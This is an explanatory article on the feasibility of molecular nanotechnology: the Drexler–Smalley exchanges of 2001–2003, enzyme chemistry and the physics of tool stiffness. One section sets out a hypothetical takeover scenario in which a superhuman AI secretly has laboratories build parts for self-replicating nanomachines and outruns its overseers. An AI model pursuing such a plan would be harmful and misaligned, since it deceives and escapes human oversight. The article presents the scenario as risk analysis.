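# Is molecular nanotechnology feasible? The Drexler–Smalley debate, the evidence since, and its use in arguments about AI risk

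## What molecular nanotechnology is and why AI risk arguments mention it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture objects with atomic precision, using machines that position reactive molecules so that each chemical bond forms at a chosen place. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set it out between 1981 and 1992. Nobody has built such a system. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued between 2001 and 2003 that it was chemically impossible. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found no scientific consensus on whether it is feasible. The question has since entered debates about artificial intelligence because some writers expect that an AI far more capable than people could develop the technology quickly and use it against them.

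"Nanotechnology" is a much broader term than "molecular nanotechnology." The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program, uses it for understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers. (A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, the width of a few atoms.) That definition includes carbon nanotubes and DNA strands that fold into designed shapes. GiveWell points out that these are not molecular nanotechnology, because they don't provide a way to program the manufacture of large objects. The 2015 federal budget assigned the initiative more than $1.5 billion, but GiveWell found no focused effort toward Drexler's goal. Progress in nanomaterials and the absence of nanofactories after decades of "nanotechnology" funding are therefore both weak evidence about whether Drexler's proposal is feasible.

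### Building by position

A covalent bond joins two atoms that share electrons, usually one pair. This holds the atoms a nearly fixed distance apart and, in a solid such as diamond, at nearly fixed angles, which makes diamond stiff. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler asked lay readers to picture atoms as beads that snap together, though he admitted that bonds are not really snaps. The picture conveys that bonds can break and form again, but it leaves out the electrons, which rearrange across several neighboring atoms during a reaction. As a result, a fragment may attach to the wrong neighbor or fail to detach from the tool carrying it.

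Chemists ordinarily let molecules collide at random in a liquid, and choose ingredients, temperature and catalysts to favor the reaction they want. This gives them little control over where on a large molecule the reaction happens. Drexler gives the example of a chemist who wants to replace exactly one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a lumpy molecule. Small molecules in solution are seldom selective enough to react with only that atom. A machine that held the large molecule still and brought the reagent to one spot could target the atom by its position alone.

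Mechanosynthesis is chemical synthesis in which mechanical positioning determines which bonds form and where. It has two basic steps, donation and abstraction. In a donation, a tool places an atom or small group of atoms on a surface. In an abstraction, the tool removes atoms, often a single hydrogen, exposing a reactive site for the next donation. A donation succeeds only if the group attaches more firmly to the surface than to the tool, at the intended site, and stays there when the tool withdraws. A long enough sequence of these steps would build a solid a few atoms at a time.

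The laboratory instrument closest to such a tool is the scanning tunneling microscope (STM). It holds a sharp conducting needle about a nanometer from a conducting surface, and a small voltage drives a current across the gap. The current changes roughly tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometer, which is less than the width of an atom. As the needle scans the surface, the instrument raises and lowers it to keep the current steady, and these movements trace out individual atoms. The needle can also push or drag atoms. IBM researchers used an STM to spell the company's name in individual xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. Xenon rarely forms covalent bonds, so this demonstrated positioning but not mechanosynthesis. Drexler had suggested in 1986 that an STM might one day hold and position molecular tools.

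### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

The idea of building things atom by atom goes back to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. The printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), starts from ordinary machinery. An operator would control ten sets of mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, each set would build ten more at a sixteenth, and so on, until a billion tiny lathes ran in parallel. Feynman expected that each stage would need new work to restore precision, and that very small parts would stick together through the weak attraction between molecules. He asked only near the end whether people could eventually arrange single atoms as they liked, provided that the arrangement was chemically stable. A physicist could then make any substance by putting the atoms where the chemist said.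 Feynman did not describe the chemistry for that step, and he guessed that chemists would learn to synthesize everything by their own methods first.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, reversed the direction by proposing to build upward from the molecules of living cells. Engineers would design proteins that fold into predictable shapes and join them into machines that work in water. These machines would build a second generation from compact solids with covalent bonds running in all three dimensions. The second generation could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures, and could therefore use highly reactive fragments that water would destroy. Drexler said openly that he was arguing by analogy, noting that people accept that someone could make a clock from zirconium without asking for a proof. According to Drexler, a skeptic had to maintain that protein design would stay out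 of reach, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. Protein design has since become an established field, and most of the doubt now concerns the step from protein machines to the second generation.

*Engines of Creation* popularized the idea and gave it its central device, the molecular assembler, a hypothetical nanoscale machine that builds structures by mechanosynthesis under programmed control. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two later proponents, compare it to an industrial robot in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler wrote that assemblers would "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. He qualified this in a note at the back of the book, saying that assemblers might have no way to build some structures that, like a stone arch, would collapse unless every piece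 were already in place. In a conversation that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler complained that critics such as Smalley had attacked a machine that could make anything, which the book had never promised.

Self-replication, in which a machine builds copies of itself that can build further copies, matters to the proposal because ordinary objects contain so many atoms. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that one processing device in a mature system might carry out 100 million reactions per second. If each reaction placed one carbon atom, about fifty trillion devices would need almost three hours to make the kilogram. Nobody could build that many devices one by one, but a single device that copied itself, and whose copies did the same, would pass that number after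 46 doublings.

The same arithmetic led to the best-known fear about the technology, "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and consume living things as raw material. Later versions of the proposal use nanofactories instead of free-living replicators. A nanofactory is a hypothetical fixed, enclosed system, perhaps the size of a desktop, in which many mechanosynthetic devices make small parts and larger devices join them into a product. It does not forage for materials. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news item on a paper Drexler published that June, reports his position that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Capacity could still grow exponentially, because one nanofactory could make the pieces of another for as long as someone supplied materials and energy and wanted more factories.

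Drexler (1992) made the technical case in *Nanosystems*, a book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its standard of proof was stricter than that of *Engines*, and it covered a narrower range of materials and products. The book first covers the physics of how far heat makes a small part shake, how often a placement goes wrong, and how much energy moving parts lose. Later chapters cover mechanosynthesis, then bearings, gears and mechanical computers, then a complete manufacturing system, and finally possible routes to building one. The summary figures, which were all calculated rather than measured, include positioning to about 0.1 nanometers, more than a million operations per second for each device, a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds, and production systems that double their own capital stock in the same time.

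Much of the book concerns "diamondoid" materials. Chemists use the word for small cage-shaped hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms are arranged as in a fragment of diamond. The smallest is adamantane (C₁₀H₁₆), and petroleum contains it and others. Proponents of nanotechnology use the word for any stiff, strongly bonded, diamond-like solid, including machine parts that nobody has made. The existence of diamondoid hydrocarbons is not evidence that anyone can build those parts.

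Drexler later came to prefer the terms "molecular manufacturing" and "atomically precise manufacturing". GiveWell used "molecular nanotechnology" only for his looser 1986 proposal and noted that Drexler considers the later proposal better supported. People commonly use the term for both, but a criticism of the small mobile assemblers in *Engines* may not apply to the fixed machinery in *Nanosystems*.

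### The AI scenario and unknown science

AI researchers are interested in molecular nanotechnology because of a scenario in which an AI system far more capable than its human overseers designs self-replicating nanomachines that they did not foresee. The AI has ordinary laboratories make the first components, perhaps without their staff knowing what they are for, and the machines multiply before anyone can respond. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined solar-powered, self-replicating "diamondoid bacteria", using "diamondoid" as nanotechnology proponents do. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a superhuman system could do, not a forecast of what it would choose. *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*, a forum announcement, attributes the book's popularity among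 AI safety writers to the same scenario. A commenter in another forum discussion, *For FAI*, considered nanotechnology just one of a dozen powerful technologies that an AI might invent or repurpose.

On that reading, the scenario illustrates unknown-science risk, which is the risk that an AI exploits a regularity or technique its human evaluators do not know about and so cannot test for. For example, evaluators can check whether a model gives useful help with a known nerve agent, but they cannot write the corresponding test for a weapon whose working principle nobody has thought of.

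The evaluators may be missing a law of nature, or only a technique that obeys laws they already know. Feynman made this distinction in a 1959 talk, saying that anti-gravity would be possible only if "the laws are not what we think", whereas people had simply not got around to writing at the atomic scale. Nanotechnology belongs with the undiscovered techniques. *Looking Forward*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, maintains that people could have conceived and analyzed it with the science of forty years earlier, though they could not have built it.

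This difference determines how much anyone can predict. Present knowledge sets no firm limits on what an unknown physical law might allow. But a new technique within known physics still needs energy, has to get rid of its heat and has to work with bonds of known strength, and chemists can calculate and test whether a proposed step is plausible. The general design for molecular nanotechnology has also been in print for decades, though nobody has working procedures for building the machine.

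### Four levels of feasibility

People who call molecular nanotechnology feasible, or infeasible, may be making any of four claims.

1. *Physics allows it.* Feynman's statement that the principles of physics do not rule out moving things atom by atom is a claim of this kind. Calculation from known laws can support it before anyone runs an experiment.
2. *Single reactions work.* A tool leaves a carbon-bearing group on a chosen silicon atom, and the bond holds when the tool pulls back. Experimenters first placed carbon on silicon mechanically in 2026.
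3. *A whole manufacturing system works.* To make Drexler's one-kilogram product in under three hours, trillions of devices would have to run together, with clean raw materials, cooling and some means of catching misplaced atoms.
4. *Someone can develop the system within a given time.* *Engines of Creation* expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, that is, between 1996 and 2036.

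Success with single reactions does not settle whether a factory would work. A tool that placed atoms correctly 99 times in 100 would be a fine experimental result, but without error correction, it would make a part requiring a thousand placements perfectly only about four times in 100,000 attempts. A failed reaction does not rule out a factory either, because a designer can look for another reaction that does the same job.

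People in this debate often talk past each other because they have different claims in mind. Smalley's objections are mainly about whether a tool can control a reaction at all. The people GiveWell interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle but disagreed about how long it would take. In a 1981 paper, Drexler concluded that people can develop molecular machinery because no principle forbids it, but he set no date. The AI scenario depends on the technology arriving early, and a nanofactory could be physically possible and eventually buildable but still a century of laboratory work away.

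## What Drexler and Smalley argued, 2001–2003

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, closed cages of carbon atoms. He studied carbon nanotubes at Rice University in Houston and campaigned for a national research program in nanoscale science. He credited *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991, with starting his own work in nanotechnology, but he objected to the molecular assembler even before the published debate. The nicknames of his two objections, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers", appear in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Bishop (1997), in a mailing-list post titled *Re*, quoted Smalley as granting that a mechanical assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometer. He doubted that it would work in the last nanometer, where bonds form.

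### The *Scientific American* article

Smalley made his case to general readers in September 2001, in the Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle was a question about how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, followed by the answer "never". Finney (2001) reproduced the central passages in *Re*, another mailing-list post, on the day the magazine arrived.

Smalley opened by comparing a chemical reaction to an intricate dance of atoms. He then calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to place a mole of them (6 × 10²³ atoms, or 12 grams of carbon). If assemblers copied themselves, however, they could become numerous enough within a minute to finish the job almost at once. He acknowledged that this prospect frightened people, then argued that such assemblers could not exist. His fat-fingers argument has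 five steps.

1. The electrons that hold atoms together do not belong to one bond alone. They respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby.
2. A machine that inserts an atom must therefore control the surrounding atoms too. Smalley put the number taking part in an ordinary reaction at five to 15.
3. Each of these atoms needs its own manipulator.
4. Manipulators consist of atoms, so they have a minimum thickness, and the reaction site is only about a nanometer across.
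5. The manipulators therefore cannot all fit, and complete control of the reaction is impossible.

The first step is standard chemistry. The fourth is sound geometry, since a probe stiff enough to hold still has to be many atoms thick just behind its point. The third step is weak because an atom in a molecule or a solid already has neighbors holding it in place. Chemists working in solution grip no atoms and still often get the product they want, so a reaction doesn't need a finger for every nearby atom. Smalley had shown that one kind of control is impossible, but not that precise chemistry requires it.

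Smalley's sticky-fingers argument was that a manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom it carried, so "it will often be impossible" to release that atom in the right spot. He then called both problems unavoidable, but a problem that arises often may still be avoidable.

Whether the cargo sticks to the tool depends on which bond breaks first. Once the tool has pressed the cargo onto a surface, the cargo is bonded to both, and pulling the tool back strains all of those bonds. If the bond to the surface breaks first, the tool takes the cargo with it.

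Because of heat, either bond may break. In a simple model where both bonds get the same number of chances to break, the odds of the wrong one breaking are about exp(−ΔE/kT). Here ΔE is the extra energy needed to break the surface bond, and kT, the typical energy of thermal motion, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. A margin of 0.1 electronvolts gives roughly one failure in 50. A margin of 0.5 electronvolts, about a seventh of the energy of a carbon–carbon single bond, gives about four failures in a billion. The tool therefore needs to hold its cargo distinctly more weakly than the surface does. For abstraction, it needs to hold the cargo more strongly than the surface does.

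Both objections concern whether single reactions work, but Smalley's conclusion was about a whole machine: "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." Freitas and Merkle complained in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that he had objected to mechanosynthesis but not to self-replication. That is correct, but the proposal would still have failed if his objections had held, because a factory that cannot carry out its basic reactions cannot copy itself.

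### The rebuttal of 2001

Drexler and seven co-authors, including Freitas and Merkle, replied later that year through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research organization that supports the proposal. They argued against the fat fingers objection that many reactions need only two reactants, and that a surface can hold one while a single tool carries the other. Freitas and Merkle later cited an experiment in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee did this with an STM, attaching carbon monoxide to single iron atoms on a metal surface.

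Smalley counted the atoms that shift during a reaction, while his opponents counted the molecules that have to meet. Two reactants can easily contain fifteen shifting atoms, so the smaller number does not refute the larger one. The rebuttal succeeds instead because bonds hold the atoms within each reactant together without outside help.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also offers a fallback if single atoms and small molecules prove too difficult to handle. Ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and machines would only have to join them. "Atomically precise" would then describe the finished product, not the way it was made. Larger parts relieve the crowding because a tool can grip them away from the reaction site, but the right bonds still have to form where two parts meet.

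Drexler and his co-authors conceded that some reactions have the sticky fingers problem but denied that all do. Their main example was the ribosome, the structure in living cells that links amino acids into proteins in an order set by a genetic message. It positions its reactants, joins them and releases the product, which would be impossible if either problem were fundamental, as Smalley had written. The ribosome refutes his universal claim, but it does not show that a machine could do the same with diamond in a vacuum. On that point, the co-authors only asked why proteins should be the sole exception.

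They also attacked Smalley's figure of a billion atoms per second. *Nanosystems* had assumed about a million, and at Smalley's rate, they wrote, diamondoid machinery would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. They took the thousandfold discrepancy as a sign that he did not know the proposal. They may have been right, but speed doesn't affect either the "fat fingers" or the "sticky fingers" objection. In 2015, Drexler himself gave a figure of 100 million reactions per second for a mature system, which is a tenth of Smalley's rate and a hundred times the rate in *Nanosystems*.

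Freitas and Merkle added that one feasible design is enough to show that something can be done, whereas a proof of impossibility has to exclude every design, including those nobody has thought of. This is a good reply to the claim that the technology could never work, but it gives no reason to think that it will, and nobody had produced a complete design. Steven Edwards noted in his 2006 book *The Nanotech Pioneers* that *Nanosystems* describes a manipulator arm of about four million atoms without specifying which atoms they are or how to assemble them.

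### Drexler's open letters

In an open letter dated April 16, 2003, which he also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists, Drexler accused Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work. He argued that his proposed assemblers would guide chemical synthesis by positioning reactive molecules and, "like enzymes and ribosomes", would not need many fingers to manipulate individual atoms. In his view, Smalley's objection to "Smalley fingers" therefore applied to a machine that nobody had proposed.

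The published record mostly supports Drexler on this point. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his 1981 paper, which describes "manipulators able to wield a variety of tools", and an arm with a tool differs from a hand with a finger for each atom. But Smalley was answering a popular idea as well as a technical one. *Engines of Creation* had invited readers to think of atoms as snapping beads, and Open Philanthropy also understood the 1986 concept as small mobile assemblers that bond atoms into stable patterns. Someone who knew only *Engines of Creation* could reasonably ask how the machine would hold an atom and let go of it.

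Drexler closed by quoting Smalley's earlier remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and that one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. He was using the second half against Smalley, who called molecular assemblers impossible, but the first half applied to Drexler's own claim that they were possible.

Smalley promised an answer within weeks. After more than two months, Drexler wrote again on July 2. *Toward closure* (Drexler, 2003) listed three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley told the US Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". In March 2003 he told a presidential advisory council that the ultimate nanotechnology builds "one atom at a time" and with molecular perfection. Drexler read the third statement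 as an apparent retraction of the second.

Drexler's letter distinguishes controlling where each atom ends up, as chemists and cells do, from gripping each atom on the way there. Smalley could support the first and reject the second without contradicting himself. This distinction is the most useful thing in the two letters because it removes "fat fingers" as an objection to mechanosynthesis in general. But neither letter describes a reaction that a tool could perform.

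### Enzymes and water

*Nanotechnology* (Baum 2003), the December 1 cover story of *Chemical & Engineering News*, brought the dispute to the American Chemical Society's readers. It consists of an introduction, Drexler's April letter, Smalley's reply, a second letter from Drexler and a final one from Smalley.

Smalley apologized for any offense, then took Drexler's letter as agreement that an assembler with fingers would never work. He tried to extend that conclusion to reactive molecules. He reasoned that a building block with several atoms would need even more fingers to keep all its atoms in line. This reasoning only restates the doubtful third step of his 2001 argument.

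Smalley then made a new point, writing that if the assembler used something like an enzyme or a ribosome, "at least now it can do precise chemistry." An enzyme is a protein with a pocket that holds particular molecules and speeds up a particular reaction between them. Drexler's supporters called Smalley's statement a retreat, but he had never doubted that molecules could do precise work on other molecules. In *Nanosecrets of Everyday Things*, a Berkeley Lab article from the time of the first exchange, Preuss quotes him as saying of molecular assemblers, "We call them catalysts." Still, the concession meant that precision does not require a finger for every atom, so the 2001 argument could no longer show that assemblers were impossible.

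Smalley offered a dilemma in its place. He argued that precise chemistry needs enzymelike tools, and that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. An assembler that depended on them could make roughly what living things make. It could not make crystals of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminum or titanium, so it could not produce lasers or fast computer memory. An assembler that worked without water would rely on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries." On this argument, single reactions can work, but there may not be enough of them to support a manufacturing system.

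The claim about water was wrong, and biochemists had known that for 19 years. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply from Drexler's side, cites the 1984 work of Zaks and Klibanov. They found that a fat-digesting enzyme from the pancreas stayed active in an almost purely organic liquid and, when dried further, kept working for hours at 100 °C. Many other enzymes that normally work in water also work in organic solvents. Some, including alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on vapors with no liquid present. Industrial chemists began using enzymes in organic solvents because most of the compounds that interest them do not dissolve in water.

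These results support Drexler less than his supporters suggested. Klibanov's phrase was "little or no water", and enzymes in dry solvents typically keep a few water molecules attached. Cells had also made and folded the proteins in water beforehand. The reactions were familiar biochemical ones, and none laid down silicon or diamond. The experiments refute the claim that enzymes need watery surroundings, but they do not demonstrate the dry chemistry Smalley was asking for. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group that sided with Drexler, said almost as much in a statement carried in Foresight Institute's *CRN*. After rejecting the argument from water, it added that "no one knows the limits of such a system."

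Smalley could also have stated his point about stability more precisely. Finished diamond and silicon survive in water, but growing them in water is difficult. A tool needs a bare, reactive site on the surface to add atoms, and water may react with that site before the tool arrives. Although some enzymes can work outside water, the watery environment that suits biology's tools is a poor one for building Drexler's preferred materials.

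### Drexler's dry alternative

Drexler's proposed nanofactories do not use water. He replied that they contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots." They use what he called machine-phase chemistry, in which conveyors and positioning devices bring reactants together instead of solvents and random thermal motion.

Drexler's best point was that positioning molecules prevents most unwanted encounters. A molecule on a tool meets only the small patch of surface beneath it, rather than everything it could react with in a flask. That patch may still contain several reactive sites within a few tenths of a nanometer of one another, and the tool can rearrange, so the method removes many side reactions but not all.

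Drexler also argued that a positioned molecule gets repeated chances to react in the best orientation, because bonded atoms vibrate more than a trillion times per second. At a million operations per second, each operation would allow about a million tries, so a reaction with one chance in a thousand on each try would be practically certain. But a competing unwanted reaction would get the same million tries, and which reaction occurs depends on the relative heights of their energy barriers. He allowed for this by claiming computer-like reliability only "for suitably chosen reactants."

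In his third claim, Drexler answered Smalley's question about what would replace water. He wrote that chemical groups fixed beside the reactive site could do what a solvent or a catalyst does in ordinary chemistry. He named no such groups and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

The feature describes only one specific reaction, in the caption to an illustration that Drexler supplied. The reaction comes from quantum-chemical calculations that Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle published in 1998. A tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and lowers it onto a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, where it attaches without crossing an energy barrier. A double bond consists of a sigma bond along the line between the atoms and a pi bond that depends on electron clouds overlapping side by side. Turning the tool by 90 degrees destroys the overlap and breaks the pi bond.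 Pulling the tool away then breaks the remaining sigma bond and leaves the carbon on the surface.

This directly answers the sticky fingers objection, because the tool holds what it carries firmly on the way down and weakens its grip before it leaves. The work was only a calculation, and experimenters would not place carbon on silicon mechanically for more than twenty years. Still, Smalley had asked to hear about the new chemistry, and he could have criticized this example of it. His last letter does not mention it, and Drexler's text does not discuss it either.

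Smalley had also asked how the machine would detect a damaged tool, and how it would find and correct errors. Drexler replied that these questions belonged to systems engineering, and that the answers involved "computers, conveyors, noise margins, and failure-tolerant redundancy." Engineers solve such problems this way in ordinary factories, but Drexler did not explain in the letter how a nanofactory would find a single misplaced atom or what it would do next.

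Drexler was more cautious about development than his critics usually allowed. He wrote that nanofactories would require a coordinated effort in several stages, not a collection of separate science projects. Researchers would make the first machines by self-assembly, perhaps with help from scanning probes. As in his 1981 paper, these machines would work in liquid and help to build more capable ones. He gave no dates or costs. The route starts in liquid and ends with dry machinery, so it has to cross the gap Smalley had pointed to. The physicist Richard Jones later judged that the way from soft systems to hard ones "remains unclear" in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines.

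### Whether position controls a reaction

Smalley opened his final letter by complaining that Drexler had stopped talking about "real chemistry" and gone back to a mechanical world. He then restated his objection without referring to fingers. Reacting molecules have to follow a particular path, which chemists call the reaction coordinate, through a space of many dimensions, but a robot arm moves in only a few. Pushing two molecules together will cause some reaction, he wrote, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want."

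Counting the coordinates supports his description. Fifteen atoms have 45 coordinates, three each. A rigid tool can move in three directions and rotate about three axes relative to the surface, so the machine sets six quantities directly, and the forces between the atoms determine the rest.

The reaction can still give the intended product. Atoms tend to move toward arrangements of lower energy, and with a good choice of reactants and approach, the easiest path leads to that product. A chemist with a flask sets none of the 45 coordinates and relies entirely on choosing reactants that behave this way. A positioning machine adds six controls but still needs suitable reactants. Drexler had agreed that if some conditions give the wrong product, one must change the conditions or make something else.

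By this stage the two men disagreed mainly about how many suitable reactions exist. Smalley thought there could only be "a very, very short list." Drexler pointed to the wide range of structures that chemists already make, including metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes. Neither supported his estimate. Smalley gave no survey of failed reactions, and Drexler's examples do not necessarily apply to a machine building one particular part. Chemists can discard by-products and accept some defects in a crystal, but such a machine has to get each bond right, or find and repair the error.

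A short list of reactions might also be enough. Ribosomes make all the proteins in a cell by forming essentially one kind of link between some twenty kinds of amino acid. A few reactions that worked reliably all over a growing diamond surface could in principle produce many shapes of diamond, provided that other reactions reloaded the tools. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a system could duplicate itself with a much more limited chemistry than Feynman's "any chemical substance." A short list would rule out only the broad promise of *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could build almost anything.

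Smalley concluded that the arm would need a tool "very much like an enzyme" at its tip, meaning a fairly large group of atoms, arranged in three dimensions, that activates one reactant and guides the other in. Drexler had no reason to object. He had written in 1994 that mechanosynthesis could use tools with "enzyme-like reaction environments", and the groups fixed beside the reactive site in his second letter fit the same description. They disagreed about Smalley's next claim, that any such system needs a liquid, which Smalley supported only with his mistaken statement about known enzymes. A liquid lets reactants drift in and products drift out, but Drexler planned to move them with conveyors. A liquid also gives a protein room to flex while it works, and neither man asked whether a stiff tool could work without flexing.

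Finally, Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as implicit agreement that the idea could not work. This does not follow, since people often lack a working strategy for things that later prove possible. The missing strategy is a much better reason to doubt that anyone could build the system soon.

### Public fear and the readers' letters

Smalley ended the exchange by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 middle and high school students near Houston. He had read 30 of the essays they wrote for the occasion. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help him show the children that self-replicating nanobots would not exist.

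Baum notes in the introduction that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because he thought talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read warning in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. Drexler argued instead that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament". He also warned that false reassurance would eventually bring a backlash against scientists.

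Drexler and Smalley were partly talking about different machines. Smalley was reassuring students about free-living replicators, while Drexler had just described fixed factories that contain none. Drexler's design addresses fears of an accident better than fears of a weapon. The Foresight Institute, which he chaired, acknowledged that people could use any sufficiently capable manufacturing technology to build dangerous replicators on purpose. Both men had a stake in the argument, since Smalley was a leading advocate of the federal program and Drexler wanted the government to fund molecular manufacturing.

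On January 26, 2004, the magazine printed eight readers' letters under the title *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate* reports Merkle's count of five in favor of molecular manufacturing, one clearly against and two apparently skeptical. This count is poor evidence of what chemists thought, because Merkle was a party to the dispute and one of the eight writers, Chris Phoenix, was research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. One writer knew of no fundamental law of physics against Drexler's ideas, and another called biology an "existence proof" for "some form of molecular manufacturing". Both remarks support the claim that physics allows molecular manufacturing, but neither settles whether the dry version is possible. The clear opponent endorsed Smalley's argument against a mechanical chemistry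 assembler.

Another reader wondered whether molecular manufacturing might violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which total disorder does not decrease. Drexler answered such doubts in a June 2004 letter to the magazine, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, by pointing out that the same reasoning would rule out crystals and living things. He was right, because a system can become more orderly as long as it releases enough heat to its surroundings. Drexler added that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. He invited opponents to criticize specific points in the published designs, and suggested that the magazine might run an article on computer modeling of mechanosynthesis if nobody came forward.

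## Evidence from physical theory and from living cells

When Smalley asked what would replace water in a dry factory, Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems*. The book applies physics that was in the textbooks by 1992 to machines that nobody had made, and it reports no experiments on molecular machines. Drexler's other main argument starts from the molecular machines in living cells. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield who wrote *Soft Machines*, accepted large parts of both arguments. His objections are more specific than Smalley's, and researchers could test most of them.

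### How *Nanosystems* argues

In *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, the thesis behind the book, Drexler (1991) assembled tools for analyzing machines with molecular parts, then used them to design such machines. The basic tool is the potential energy surface, a landscape that gives the energy of a group of atoms in every possible arrangement. Each valley is a stable structure. The steeper its walls, the stiffer the structure, and the higher the lowest pass into the next valley, the less often heat will push the atoms into a different structure. The exact landscape of a large structure takes too long to compute, so designers often use molecular mechanics, which treats bonds roughly as springs.

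The later chapters of *Nanosystems* build on these results. For example, a tool's stiffness determines how far heat moves it, and therefore how often it misses. Drexler needs only one workable design for each function, so he can choose designs that are easy to analyze and give them wide safety margins.

The conclusions therefore describe how a part with a particular structure would behave if it existed. Other people can check the steps without building anything. But an error in the initial physics affects every later step, and a calculation about a finished part does not show how to make it.

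Jones wrote on Soft Machines that the book has no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, but he complained that later research had overtaken some of its estimates and that many vital components were still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, was more sympathetic. He found that the mathematics seems to work well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. He also found that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments. His review had reached only the fifth of the book's sixteen chapters, so it had not yet examined energy loss, bearings or motors in detail.

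### Heat and stiffness

At room temperature every part of a machine vibrates. A tool can't hold a molecule at an exact point, and can only pull it back when heat pushes it away. *Biotechnology as a route to nanotechnology* (2010) treats this pull as a spring whose force grows in proportion to the displacement. The spread in position is then

σ² = kT / kₛ

where σ is the typical distance from the target in one direction, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and kₛ is the stiffness in newtons per meter (N/m). The formula follows from a standard result in statistical physics. Heat gives each springlike motion an average stored energy of ½kT, and a spring displaced by a distance x stores ½kₛx².

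At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A stiffness of 10 N/m gives a variance of 4.14 × 10⁻²² square meters, so σ is about 0.02 nanometers. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometers long, so the tool typically strays by about an eighth of a bond length. With a stiffness of 0.1 N/m, σ is about 0.2 nanometers, which is longer than the bond, so the tool is too loose to select a site.

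The error rate changes much more steeply with stiffness than σ does. Neighboring sites on a diamond surface can be about 0.25 nanometers apart. Suppose a placement goes wrong whenever the tool strays more than halfway to the next site on either side. At a stiffness of 10 N/m, this happens less than once in a billion placements. At 5 N/m, it happens about once in 80,000, and at 0.1 N/m, more than half the time. This simple model ignores the chemistry, which may reduce errors by making the wrong site slower to react, but it shows why a designer would work hard to double a tool's stiffness.

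That is the main reason Drexler wanted diamond and similar solids. Diamond is several hundred times stiffer than a typical protein, so a protein arm of the same shape would shake 15 to 20 times as far. The shaking also depends on the arm's shape. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives thermal displacements for diamondoid rods (in the proponents' sense of the word) that are 10 nanometers long. A rod 1 nanometer wide is displaced by about 0.01 nanometers, and one 0.3 nanometers wide by 0.10. These figures fit a rod that stretches and shrinks, but bending moves the tip farther. By the standard formula for a beam clamped at one end, the tip of the 1-nanometer-wide rod would swing sideways by about 0.13 nanometers. Resistance to bending increases with the fourth power of a beam's width, so a thick arm solves much of the problem. The manipulator arm in *Nanosystems* is 30 nanometers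 wide and 100 long, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

Cooling also helps, though more slowly, because σ falls only with the square root of the temperature. The loose 0.1 N/m tool would have to operate at about 3 kelvins, slightly colder than boiling liquid helium, to match the stiff tool at room temperature. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomically precise manufacturing, suggests cooling in its *APM Q and A* for anyone who prefers a less stiff device. It also argues that thousands of researchers have already disproved the objection from thermal noise by imaging and moving single atoms.

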